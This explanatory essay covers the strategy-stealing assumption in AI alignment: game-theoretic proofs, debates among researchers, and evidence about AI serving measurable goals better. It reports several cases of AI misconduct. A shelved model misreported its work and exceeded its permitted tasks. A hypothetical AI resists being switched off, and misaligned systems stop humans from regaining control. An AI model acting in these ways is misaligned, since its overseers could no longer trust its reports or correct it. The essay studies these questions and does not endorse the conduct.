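# When good values lose a fair competition: the strategy-stealing assumption and how it fails

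## What the assumption claims and what counts as a failure

The strategy-stealing assumption holds that whatever an agent with other values can do to gain influence over the long-run future, agents with good values and similar resources can do something analogous and gain about as much. If this is true, agents with good values keep at least their initial share of that influence. The name comes from game theory. The researcher Paul Christiano gave it its present use in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users or designers intend.

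In Christiano's example, humans control 99% of resources, and AI systems with unrelated goals control 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to what humans want. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1% of resources, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry every group ends up with as much as the AI systems, and together the groups hold 99%. Jessica Taylor had proved a result of this kind for a restricted class of games. Applying it to the real world requires the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that each group has a strategy available to it that is as effective as the AI systems' strategy.

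The groups acquire flexible influence, meaning control over resources or decisions whose final use they can settle later. Christiano insists on flexibility because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Strategies for making money are easy to match, since an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Other strategies are harder to match. People who prefer to deal with those who share their values gain only in proportion to how common those values are, so a majority can match a minority's gains but not the reverse. A parliament with obscure procedures might favour one set of values in a way that nobody else can reproduce from inside it, and the others would need the option of setting up a different parliament.

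Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption can fail. He concluded that it is not strictly true but is close enough to the truth to act on while studying those failures. Some readers took his list as proof that the assumption is mostly false.

### Where the name comes from

In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) set out the original argument, which they credit to the mathematician John Nash. In the board game Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red tries to connect top to bottom and Blue left to right. A full board always has exactly one winner, so the game cannot end in a draw, and one player must have a winning strategy.

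Suppose the second player has the winning strategy. The first player can then colour any hexagon and from there on follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If it ever requires a hexagon she already owns, she colours another one at random. An extra hexagon is never a disadvantage in Hex, so she wins. But the players cannot both win, so the supposition was false and the first player has the winning strategy.

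The "stolen" strategy in this proof is hypothetical, so nobody has to watch an opponent and copy the moves. Christiano had to explain this to commenters on his post, including Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, who thought "strategy matching" would be a clearer name. In a duel, the claim is that a gunfighter has an option as good as his opponent's from the start, which is to draw first himself. The objection that he would be dead before he finished copying his opponent's draw therefore doesn't apply.

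Two features of Hex do not come free in the world at large. The rules of the game guarantee that the players' positions are symmetric and that an extra move does no harm, whereas in a contest over the future somebody has to argue for both. The proof also gives no hint of what the winning move is. Bodwin and Grossman showed that this is no accident of presentation. For a general class of games that includes Hex, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard: at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It stays that hard even when draws are impossible. (Particular games in the class can still be easy.)

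Computational difficulty by itself favours neither side, since both have to search for plans. It matters if the rival can find plans that good agents cannot find or use. Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's judgement might see an opponent gathering better resources and still be unable to respond, much as someone playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is getting the better position without knowing what to do about it. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its plan, but would aim for flexible influence. He agreed that the assumption asserts that a plan for a fixed goal can always be translated into a plan for flexible influence, and he regarded unsolved alignment as the most obvious way for this to fail.

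### Labour, values and the things valued

Whether good values can compete is a separate question from whether humans can. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk that discusses the assumption, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what is valued. His example is a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard supplies the labour, and the parent's care for the children directs it. The children are what is valued, and they don't need to be good at guarding. (Carlsmith dates Christiano's post to 2021, but it appeared on 16 September 2019.)

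Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be wildly uncompetitive once AI systems can do nearly all work and technology approaches its limits. In his view, anyone whose idea of a good future requires people to do economically important work would have to restrain competition severely. But human values could still direct the labour of machines. He sketches a world in which everyone has a highly competitive AI assistant that earns money and provides protection, then gives its owner the resources to spend on whatever they care about. He finds this picture strange and doubts that values separate so cleanly from the power to pursue them. Still, if something like this is possible, human values could remain competitive even when human labour is not.

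The disadvantage at issue comes from what good values require. It is separate from the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, or loss of performance, of using an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Even if engineers eliminated that tax, so that pointing an AI at one goal was as easy as pointing it at any other, good values might still put an agent at a disadvantage. For example, an agent that refuses to lie gives up whatever it could have gained by lying, however well its AI works.

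For Carlsmith, what is good includes familiar things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and enough reflection on what is good. He leaves the exact list open. He requires only that power as such is not what makes something good, because otherwise the winner of any contest would be good by definition.

### Two ways to lose an arms race

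Competition can go badly for good values in two different ways, and Carlsmith criticizes *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay on destructive competition, for not distinguishing them. He uses an arms race as his example. The figures here are invented to show the difference.

Two states each have an income of 100 a year. Each spends 40 on weapons because the other does, although both would be just as safe if each spent 10. This is a negative-sum dynamic, meaning competition that ends in a result worse for every participant than some available alternative. The remedy is an agreement that each side can trust the other to keep. Carlsmith grants that such agreements are difficult, but he is fairly hopeful about them because better technology may make commitments more credible and nobody wants the waste.

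Now suppose the treaty is in force and each state has 90 left to spend. One spends 30 on care for the old and the sick, which is part of what it values, and reinvests 60. The other values only its own expansion and reinvests all 90. Neither could do better without the other doing worse, so the outcome is Pareto-efficient. Yet the caring state makes only 40% of the new investment, and if both earn the same return, its share of the joint economy shrinks every year. No further treaty can fix this, because the expanding state would have to give up something it wants, and anything the caring state paid it to do so would come out of the caring state's own share.

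Christiano's post has the same structure. He expects groups of agents with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time, since any inefficient outcome could be changed in a way that all of them would welcome. The strategy-stealing assumption is about which efficient outcome they reach, and therefore how much weight each set of preferences gets. Coordination may stay hard for much longer than he expects, but even if it became easy, that would only eliminate waste and leave this question open.

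We can therefore ask two questions about any story in which competition defeats good values. Is there an available alternative that all parties prefer? If the parties adopted it, would good values still lose share relative to their starting resources?

If there is such an alternative and good values would keep their share under it, the problem is waste, and the remedy is diplomacy. If they would lose share even then, the assumption has failed, whatever else is also wrong. Sometimes no alternative pleases everyone, and the test is then whether good values keep their share in the actual outcome. Many real cases involve both problems. In the arms race above, the treaty saves each side 30, but the caring state still loses share. It is right to sign anyway, because a smaller share can be worth more once the waste is gone. A failure of the assumption is therefore a reason to look beyond agreements,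 but not to reject them.

The answers can change with the rival's values. If one of the two states valued weapons for their own sake, the treaty would no longer appeal to both, and the problem would be a conflict of aims rather than shared waste.

### Three uses of one phrase

Writers on AI use "strategy-stealing" in at least three ways. In Christiano's post it is a premise. He wanted to be able to argue that deploying a certain kind of AI would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption holds.

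Wei Dai instead read the phrase as a research goal, meaning that people should work to make the assumption true. He pointed out that this proposal depends on two further beliefs, that people would get most of what they really want if the assumption held and that making it hold is not too difficult. If either is wrong, people would do better to work on something else, such as getting governments to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all. Christiano replied that he had meant the premise and would be glad of a separate name for the goal. Wei Dai then noticed that the premise itself mixed two claims. The claim that the result is acceptable is stronger than the claim that humans gain their share of flexible influence, because people can misuse influence they have won fairly.

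The term is also used for a property of a single AI system, rather than a contest between agents. A system has this property if it is equally good at pursuing all the different things its users might want from it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, tried to make this precise in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. If a system does as well on some objective as an agent that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of possible policies, with simpler policies weighted more heavily, its optimization power for that objective is −log₂ *q*. A system that matches a random pick from the best 1/1,024 has 10 bits. A system with 10 bits for raising profits and 3 for protecting what its users find hard to measure would shift the future towards profits even if no hostile party existed. The property bears on the premise because good agents who rely on a system without it will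 fall behind rivals whose goals the system serves better. But even if a system had the property perfectly, its owners could still lose for some other reason.

### Naming the rival

The assumption is indefensible as a claim about every possible opponent. One member of Carlsmith's audience called it obviously crazy, and Carlsmith conceded that it would be surprising if no value system had an advantage over one's own. He also admitted that a critic who can choose any rival has an unfairly easy job, because the critic can always invent one whose values happen to reward winning. The assumption is attractive because of a much narrower case, in which a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, competes with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources and will do whatever gets them, and they differ only in what they build at the end.

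Judging whether the assumption holds therefore requires naming a rival, stating its resources, and explaining how it would come to exist. Every alleged disadvantage of good agents is relative to that rival. Refusing to lie is no disadvantage if the rival also refuses, and neither is needing to protect fragile human bodies if the rival also has bodies to protect. Some rivals will also have weaknesses that good agents lack.

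Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on Christiano's post, sorted most of the eleven failures by their source: influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others, real contests are not zero-sum, and humans care about more than long-term influence. His grouping suggests an order in which to examine a contest with a specific rival. It is best to check first which conditions of the mathematical argument the contest meets, and then whether AI systems and institutions serve the rival's goals better. After that, one can ask how much good agents spend on the present, how they treat risk, which methods they refuse to use, and how long they stop to think. The next checks are whether other parties can change the minds of the living humans that good agents depend on, and whether the rival can gain through threats, gambles or coalitions. Rivals that value growth for its own sake are the hardest and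 come last, because good agents may pass every earlier check and still lose to them.

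## The mathematical argument and the conditions it needs

To get from 99% of resources to 99% of the future, Christiano relies on a theorem that the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved about an abstract game. The proof is a few lines long and undisputed, but people disagree about how closely the real contest resembles the game.

### The game

Taylor's game has *n* players and one round. Each player picks an action from the same set, without knowing the value of *x*, some fact about the environment. The actions and *x* determine each player's share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1, which makes this a unit-sum game.

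The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose Ann plays red and gets 30% while Bob plays blue and gets 10%. If they had swapped actions and everyone else's choice had stayed the same, Ann would have got 10% and Bob 30%.

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and every player belongs to exactly one. Its policy is a probability distribution over joint choices, so the members can toss one coin and all act on the result. Taylor asked how large an expected share a coalition can secure whatever the unknown fact *x* turns out to be, such as which source of energy will be cheapest in a century. She wanted a guarantee that did not depend on guessing *x* well.

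### Why a minority gets no guarantee

Taylor first showed that in some symmetric unit-sum games any coalition with more than half of the players can take almost everything. In her example, each player names a whole number from 1 to *k*. Those who name the most popular number divide the prize equally, and the rest get nothing. The members of the majority all name the same randomly chosen number, which makes it the most popular. An outsider has only a 1 in *k* chance of guessing it.

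With 100 players, a coalition of 60 and *k* = 1,000, each of the 40 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right number, and would then share the prize with at least 60 others. Together the outsiders can expect at most 40/61,000 of the prize, or less than 0.07%, even though they make up 40% of the players and the rules treat all players the same.

No policy can therefore guarantee a minority a fixed fraction of the prize in every symmetric game. A minority may still do well in a particular contest, but an argument that it will must rely on the details of that contest.

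### How copying protects a majority

Taylor proved that larger coalitions do have a guarantee. Let *k* be any whole number greater than 1, and suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players. Given the other players' policy, the coalition has a policy that gets it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, whatever *x* is.

The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as a single rival. The coalition divides itself into *k* − 1 groups, each with as many members as the rival, and any players left over do as they like. Each group draws its actions from the rival's own policy, independently of the other groups. All *k* groups, including the rival, are then the same size and play the same policy in a game that is symmetric across players, so they expect equal shares. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, because the leftover players' shares are never negative. The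 rival therefore expects at most 1/*k*, and the coalition expects the rest.

In a game with 10,000 players and *k* = 100, 100 players belong to the rival. The other 9,900 form 99 groups of 100, and each group plays the rival's policy. All 100 groups expect the same share, 1%, so the majority expects 99%. Whether the rival's bet on an energy source turns out well or badly, every group has made the same bet, so the rival gains no advantage over the others.

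The argument guarantees the majority's share only on average. In a game where one group takes the whole prize, the majority has a 99% chance of winning it and a 1% chance of getting nothing.

Copying also requires no more coordination than the rival already has. Players within each copying group must act together as closely as the rival's members do, but the groups don't need to know one another or share a secret. The number-naming majority needed a secret that 60 players shared and no outsider knew. Taylor thought this implausible for a large coalition, since a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

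### A majority that loses

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found that a majority sometimes cannot get even its proportional share, and a reader suggested a simple game that shows why. Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and those who chose the less popular colour split the money equally.

Two of the players form a pair and choose different colours. The other three can do one of two things:

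- If all three choose blue, four players are on blue and one is on red. The three lose 3 in total. The pair loses 1 on its blue player and gains 4 on its red one, for a profit of 3.
- If they split 2 to 1, with two on blue, then three players are on blue and two on red. Each red player receives 1.50. The three lose 2 and gain 1.50, so they are down 0.50, and the pair is up 0.50.

Choosing red instead of blue only swaps the colours. The best the three can do is lose 0.50, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

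Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game. The blue players now get nothing and each red player gets half the prize. The three hold 60% of the seats and get 50% of the prize. This equals Taylor's guarantee for *k* = 2, so nobody can prove a better guarantee for a coalition of that size.

Copying works here. Two of the three can choose different colours, as the pair does, and earn the same 0.50. The third player has nobody to form a group with, and whichever colour he picks becomes the popular one, so he loses 1. The trouble comes from this leftover player and not from a general penalty on majorities. With seven players, as one commenter pointed out, a majority of four splits evenly and comes out ahead.

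Armstrong extended the game to any number of colours. If the minority has *m* members and there are *m* colours, each member takes a different one. Suppose the majority can form *q* full groups of that size. Its best play then leaves the minority with exactly 1/(*q* + 1) of the unit-sum prize, so Taylor's bound is exact for every size of rival. The guarantee depends on how many times the rival fits into the majority:

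| Rival's share of players | Whole groups of that size in the majority | Majority's share of players | Majority's guaranteed share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 2 | 70% | 66.7% |
| 34% | 1 | 66% | 50% |
| 40% | 1 | 60% | 50% |

The remainder hardly matters against a small rival, but the majority can lose 16 percentage points because of it against a rival that controls a little over a third. In practice, this loss arises only if a group smaller than the rival does worse for its size, as it would if a plan needed a minimum scale to work.

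### What each condition means in the world

The first condition is that every group has the same options. The proof needs this to give each group that copies the rival the same expected share as the rival. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog essay, illustrates the argument with hedge funds. A fund with $1 million gives $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. It splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000, has each follow the competitor's strategy, and should keep 90% of the wealth. But if the competitor makes its money by training a machine learning model on old prices, and the fund employs nobody who can do that, knowing about the model doesn't help. Having the competitor's code and data might be enough, because sufficiently detailed instructions take little skill to follow.

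Taylor herself raised a related worry. In her game an action is the same whoever takes it, but in the world the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent stands. If a rival beside a river builds a dam, a group in a desert gains nothing by copying it. She suggested treating "actions" as ways of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, such as "develop the cheapest energy source nearby". She did not see how to interpret another agent's behaviour in that way, and left the question open. The more generally an action is described, the more the result of copying it depends on the copier's own ability. For example, a group in any position can adopt the plan "do whatever makes the most money", but the plan helps only if the group is already good at making money.

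The majority also has to know the rival's policy. Taylor proved that there is a good reply to every rival policy, but the reply she constructed is a copy, and others can't copy a firm that guards its methods or an AI system that hides its plans. Knowing the rival's policy makes up for ignorance about the world. If the majority had sound odds for *x*, John von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory would give it one randomised policy that secures the same expected share against every rival policy, at least when players and actions are finite in number. Without such odds, it has to rely on the rival's guess about *x*. Christiano's answer is that good agents can run the same search as the rival. They then don't need to spy, but they still have to search equally well.

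The argument depends heavily on the total prize being fixed. Suppose the rival's policy is to attack everyone else. The groups that copy it then attack everyone else too, including one another. In a unit-sum game this doesn't harm the majority, because the survivors divide the whole prize and 99 of the 100 groups belong to the majority. A real war, however, would destroy some of the prize. If it destroyed 60%, symmetry would still give the majority an expected 99% of what remained, but that would be only 39.6% of the original. The majority might do better to give the rival part of the prize in exchange for peace.

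Christiano argued that the total at stake in the contest over the long-run future is nearly fixed, because facts about distant stars mostly determine what is achievable. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. He made an exception for extinction. Another exception would be a race in which the parties use up resources to get ahead of each other. Wei Dai objects that the world in general, and technological races in particular, are obviously not zero-sum. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the contest would be mostly unit-sum for people who care about long-run resources if alignment were almost completely solved.

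The count of shares in Taylor's theorem is also meaningful only if a share is as useful to good agents as it is to the rival. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that killing every human might make an AI system more powerful, but humans could not use that plan to gain influence even if they knew every detail of it. The essay proposes copying how the system thinks instead of what it does, which again assumes that the thinking works equally well for other goals.

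Even if influence is perfectly flexible, the argument depends on how much value a given share of it produces. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written under Hubinger's guidance, points out that Christiano's model treats 99% of the influence as giving humans about 99% of the best result they could have achieved. Someone who thinks that most of the value lies in using all the resources in one coordinated way would reject that assumption, and someone who regards a 1% chance of losing everything as much worse than a certain loss of 1% might reject it too.

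Finally, good agents need to make up at least half of the players. Taylor's proof treats everyone else as a single opposing group, so a coalition with 40% has no guarantee even if its largest single opponent has only 5%. Taylor called the theorem good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems turn out to be aligned. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's post for a newsletter on alignment research, agreed that humans with 99% of resources and aligned AI would probably keep them, provided they did not fight among themselves. He was less sure how they would get there. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, leaving unaligned AI with most of the resources. The fund that gives away a tenth of its money by mistake illustrates the more favourable route, in which humanity starts with everything and hands over a little.

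### How far people lean on the result

Taylor agreed with a commenter that her theorem guarantees a majority no more than its proportional share, and she called this unsurprising. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* is more critical of the theorem's use. It finds that neither the number-naming result nor the copying result strongly justifies Christiano's more general claim, because the first concerns one very special game and the second requires a coalition of a certain size and knowledge of the other players' strategies. It also considers the strategy-stealing assumption practically impossible to make true, but keeps it as a way of thinking about competition.

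Christiano defended the assumption only as a good enough approximation and did not claim that the theorem settled the matter. The assumption appealed to him partly because it lowers the standard that alignment research has to meet. An AI system would only have to gather influence for humans as well as a rival gathers it for itself, without knowing what humans ultimately want. He also thought that a large majority has options the theorem leaves out, such as stopping a minority from doing something harmful instead of matching it.

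The list of failures persuaded some readers that the assumption is mostly false. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and rationality, who reviewed the post for LessWrong, the forum where it had appeared. He thought an unaligned force would have enough strategic and tactical advantages to "punch above its weight" even under close to ideal conditions, and the events of 2020 had left him highly sceptical that conditions would be anywhere near ideal. Another commenter thought Christiano should have concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false in this context and not worth thinking about.

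That last step goes too far, because the theorem is useful even where its conditions fail. Given the theorem, anyone who predicts that good values will lose has to name the condition that fails. Defenders of the phrase say they work in much this way, looking for specific reasons why the assumption fails in a given situation and trying to estimate how much each one matters. But people do sometimes cite the assumption as if it were itself a theorem. Taylor's result doesn't justify that, because it doesn't cover contests that only roughly meet its conditions.

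"Approximately true" can mean very different things depending on whether a disadvantage occurs once or every year. If a paperclip-maximiser receives 10% of all resources and turns them into paperclips, everyone else loses that 10% and no more. A difference in growth rates, however, compounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that good agents start with 99% of resources and grow by 4% a year, while a rival starts with 1% and grows by 5%. The good agents' strategy is nearly as good as the rival's in any given year, but after about 480 years the rival has half of everything, and if nothing interrupts the process it ends up with almost all of it.

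## AI systems and institutions that serve some goals better than others

Christiano's list of failures begins with AI alignment, which he considers the most important. If people can build capable AI but cannot align it, then "build a very capable AI" is a good strategy only for those who happen to like what the AI pursues. In his example, every sufficiently smart AI tries to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone who wants paperclips benefits from building one. Anyone else who builds one gives more influence to a goal they don't share, and anyone who refrains falls behind. In terms of Taylor's theorem, the groups no longer have the same options, because building the AI adds influence to the same goal whichever group builds it.

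In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan about how this might happen, Christiano compared misaligned AI systems to bad employees, except that there might be ten of them for every human and they would do nearly all the important thinking. The future would then be a compromise between human flourishing and whatever the systems were pursuing, such as making paperclips. If the systems were far more competent than humans, their goals might shape almost all of it.

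He thought people could not easily take the work back, because they would have nobody comparably efficient to give it to and because, by the time they noticed a problem, the systems could stop them. He expected that by default humans would lose control gradually rather than in a war. They would be like a very rich person whose instructions never have any effect and who cannot find out whom to hold accountable. On paper, such a person still has the same share of resources, so to judge whether good values have kept their share, we have to look at control as well as ownership.

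### When AI serves measurable goals better

An AI system may try to do whatever its user asks and still be much better at some requests than at others. One possible cause is how developers train it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a system attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits tasks such as writing code that must pass tests. It is much harder to apply to writing an essay that leaves its readers wiser, because nobody knows how to write a program that scores this. Carlsmith likewise contrasts clicks, which are easy to measure, with goodness, which people have often thought is hard to measure.

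Hubinger treats strategy-stealing as a property that a single AI system has if it serves all its users' aims equally well. He expects the first very capable systems to be about as well aligned as one another, so he focuses mainly on unevenness within a system rather than on a good AI facing a bad one. He imagines an AI that tries to do what people want but has not worked out for them what that is. If it serves some of their values better than others, resources shift towards those values and away from what people actually prefer, even if nobody has hostile aims.

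A commenter asked why people could not tell such a system to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. That might be enough for a system with no competitors, but in a contest it would put the system at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't hold back. The commenter also doubted that anyone could separate a system's skill from its goals well enough to check that the skill is neutral, or that "neutral" means anything apart from a particular environment. For example, a system that is good at making money is useful for many goals only where money buys most things.

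Suppose two publishers start with equal funds and use the same AI. One wants clicks, and the other wants readers who understand politics. If the AI quadruples the clicks each pound buys but raises understanding per pound by only 50%, it helps the first publisher more. If clicks also bring in advertising money, the first publisher will grow faster too.

The second publisher can get round this by having its AI run a click business too and saving the profit until AI gets better at teaching. This works because profit is as easy to measure as clicks. The savings are the kind of flexible influence Christiano's argument relies on, and they keep the publisher's share of resources at half. But they don't help readers who need to understand an election this year. AI that serves some goals better than others therefore does the most harm to agents whose aims are both hard to measure and urgent.

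### Whether a deferential AI can keep up

Christiano wants AI that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from its user. It would serve what the user wants in the near term, including the wish to stay in control, and leave the user's ultimate values to be settled later. Wei Dai thinks corrigibility is fundamentally in tension with long-run success, because users misjudge which resources will matter later, such as reputations, strategic locations and technologies that take years to develop. An AI that defers to their mistaken judgments will do worse than a rival with superhuman long-range plans. He compares this to chess, where a player losing to a superhuman program can recover only by handing every decision to an AI that plays directly to win.

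Christiano replied that the user's instruction can be broad, something like "make me money, and make sure I remain in control of the company and its profits" rather than "start a car company". An AI with that instruction can plan as far ahead as the rival does. If the user expects the rival's kind of resources to be more useful than her own, her AI serves her better by gathering that kind instead.

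Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described AI systems with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that the argument for safety relied on narrow preferences and the argument for competitiveness on broad ones. Christiano answered that the narrow tasks belonged to one step in training. The AI people used would learn from a still smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would reflect all the information unaligned systems had. He also explained that he used "preferences" to mean what users would want on reflection. A user may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so the AI has to aim at what she would count as control if she understood the situation.

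Acting on what its user would want on reflection makes an AI more competitive but less deferential in the ordinary sense. Wei Dai noted that such an AI might resist being switched off if it had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier definition of corrigibility was meant to rule out this resistance. Christiano thought people might want to enforce deference in every case as a safeguard, even where they would not prefer it on reflection. He also agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and he expected most failures to happen because it wasn't.

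Wei Dai's objection does not specify how much a user needs to understand. The chess player in his example falls behind if he insists on understanding every move, but not if he delegates the game. Wei Dai distinguished between understanding a plan and evaluating it with the help of other AI systems. An AI that acts only on plans its user understands cannot match a superhuman strategy. An AI might match one if other systems can reliably check its plans for the user.

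Christiano's reply leaves open whether developers can train an AI to follow the whole instruction. A program can score how well an AI follows "make me money" by reading a bank balance, but no such program exists for "make sure I remain in control". If training works much better for the part that a program can score, the user may end up with a very competitive business that she no longer controls, like the rich person in Christiano's comparison.

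### Institutions that run on what they can count

Organisations can favour some goals over others in much the same way. Christiano lists this as a separate failure of the assumption. Values have a structural advantage if people can build effective institutions around them more easily than around other values.

Large organisations are likely to serve some goals better than others, partly because their leaders cannot watch everyone work and so reward what they can count. Suppose one hospital group aims to perform as many operations as possible, and another aims to treat patients kindly. Head office can count operations in every branch, but it cannot easily tell whether the nurses are kind. The first group might grow to fifty hospitals and keep pursuing its aim, while the second stops doing so after five. The first group's goal would then gain influence relative to the second's, even if both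 groups began with the same money and equally able staff.

Christiano worries about long-term generalisations of short-term metrics. A purely short-term focus tends to correct itself, because a company that sacrifices everything to this quarter's sales eventually loses to one that invests. A company that maximises its sales over the next fifty years doesn't have this weakness, but its goal may still leave out most of what people care about.

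He is less concerned about institutions than about AI. He considers them much weaker than humans in the relevant sense, expects this to remain true for some time, and hopes that similar principles will help to align both. If AI alignment were not a problem, he would worry about institutions more. His reasons for reassurance apply less to an organisation that hands most of its work to AI systems trained on measurable results, because fewer people can then notice what the measurements leave out. Comparing organisations as they grow could show whether they lose the aims they cannot measure while keeping the others.

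### Evidence from programming and research

If AI serves measurable goals better, its work should look better to an automatic scorer than to an expert. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested this in its *Research Update* (2025) on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the original programmers' tests. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

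The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. The researchers estimated very roughly that a human would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the average time the original tasks had taken.

Both projects had high standards, and the agent had only basic tools. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that passed the automated tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after feedback, so METR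 does not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

Open-ended research depends even more on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 of model use per question and computing time for experiments. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

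The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they discarded hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

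AI agents have sometimes beaten human experts on research tasks that are scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite a system by Wen and colleagues, in which agents worked in parallel to find better ways to train a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision. This is relevant to alignment because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the performance of the model they trained, and Wen and colleagues reported an improvement over a limited human comparison. Actors with good values can therefore turn some of their own problems into scored tasks, but this helps them only if the score measures what they need.

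The gap may not last. METR's agent made decent though incomplete progress on the softer requirements, and performance on these could be improving as quickly as the core programming, even though it lags behind. AI judges might also supply rewards for work that no ordinary program can score, but the research experiment gives some reason for caution. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and these self-reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. The experiment only supplied the verdicts as comments, and training on them might work better.

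All these experiments compare kinds of task, so applying their results to values requires another assumption. A paperclip-maximiser also needs sound research and maintainable code, so poor judgement would hold it back too. The gap favours a rival only if the rival's goals require less of the work that is hard to score. A direct test would give the same AI system equal resources to pursue the rival's goal and one's own, then ask experts how far it got with each.

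### A case of the alignment tax

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

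Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Training may have rewarded finished tasks, which are easy to check, more effectively than honest reporting, but OpenAI has not established this and plans to investigate the cause.

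The decision looks like an alignment tax paid in practice, though nobody has published its size. OpenAI gave up whatever an October release would have earned. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that its main rival, Anthropic, launched a new model the same day. But OpenAI is keeping the underlying model for further training, so the cost may turn out to be a delay. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, and a careless company that released it would lose some customers too. Only the part of the loss that such a company could have avoided counts as a tax. (Pauses in training can have a similar cost, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that differences in caution might put the two companies on different release timelines.)

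The trade-off does not appear with every new model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the version before the one it shelved, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but if it is right, developers can sometimes improve alignment from one model to the next, and the size of the tax depends partly on how good their methods are.

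### Disadvantages that would survive perfect alignment

Carlsmith regards technical alignment as a less fundamental version of the question whether goodness can compete, because better engineering cannot remove a disadvantage that comes from the goal itself. If an AI's owner refuses to lie, better alignment only makes the AI refuse more reliably. Carlsmith thinks this is the clearest way to express a worry people associate with work such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, that something frightening would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

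This is compatible with Christiano's ranking, because Carlsmith asks what problems would remain if the one Christiano ranks first were solved. Carlsmith admits that real cases rarely divide so neatly, and that agents can also lose by making mistakes.

Still, we can often tell which kind of disadvantage a side faces by imagining that both sides have an AI that serves every goal equally well. A publisher would then stop losing ground if it had fallen behind only because its AI was bad at teaching, but not if it had fallen behind because it refused to print lies.

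## Spending on the present, patience and attitudes to risk

Good agents want to live well now, so they spend money on raising children, treating the sick and taking holidays. They cannot also invest that money in future influence, and no AI can change this, however well it serves every goal. Some rivals don't have this expense. A paperclip-maximiser, for example, can put off making paperclips for as long as waiting will get it more of them.

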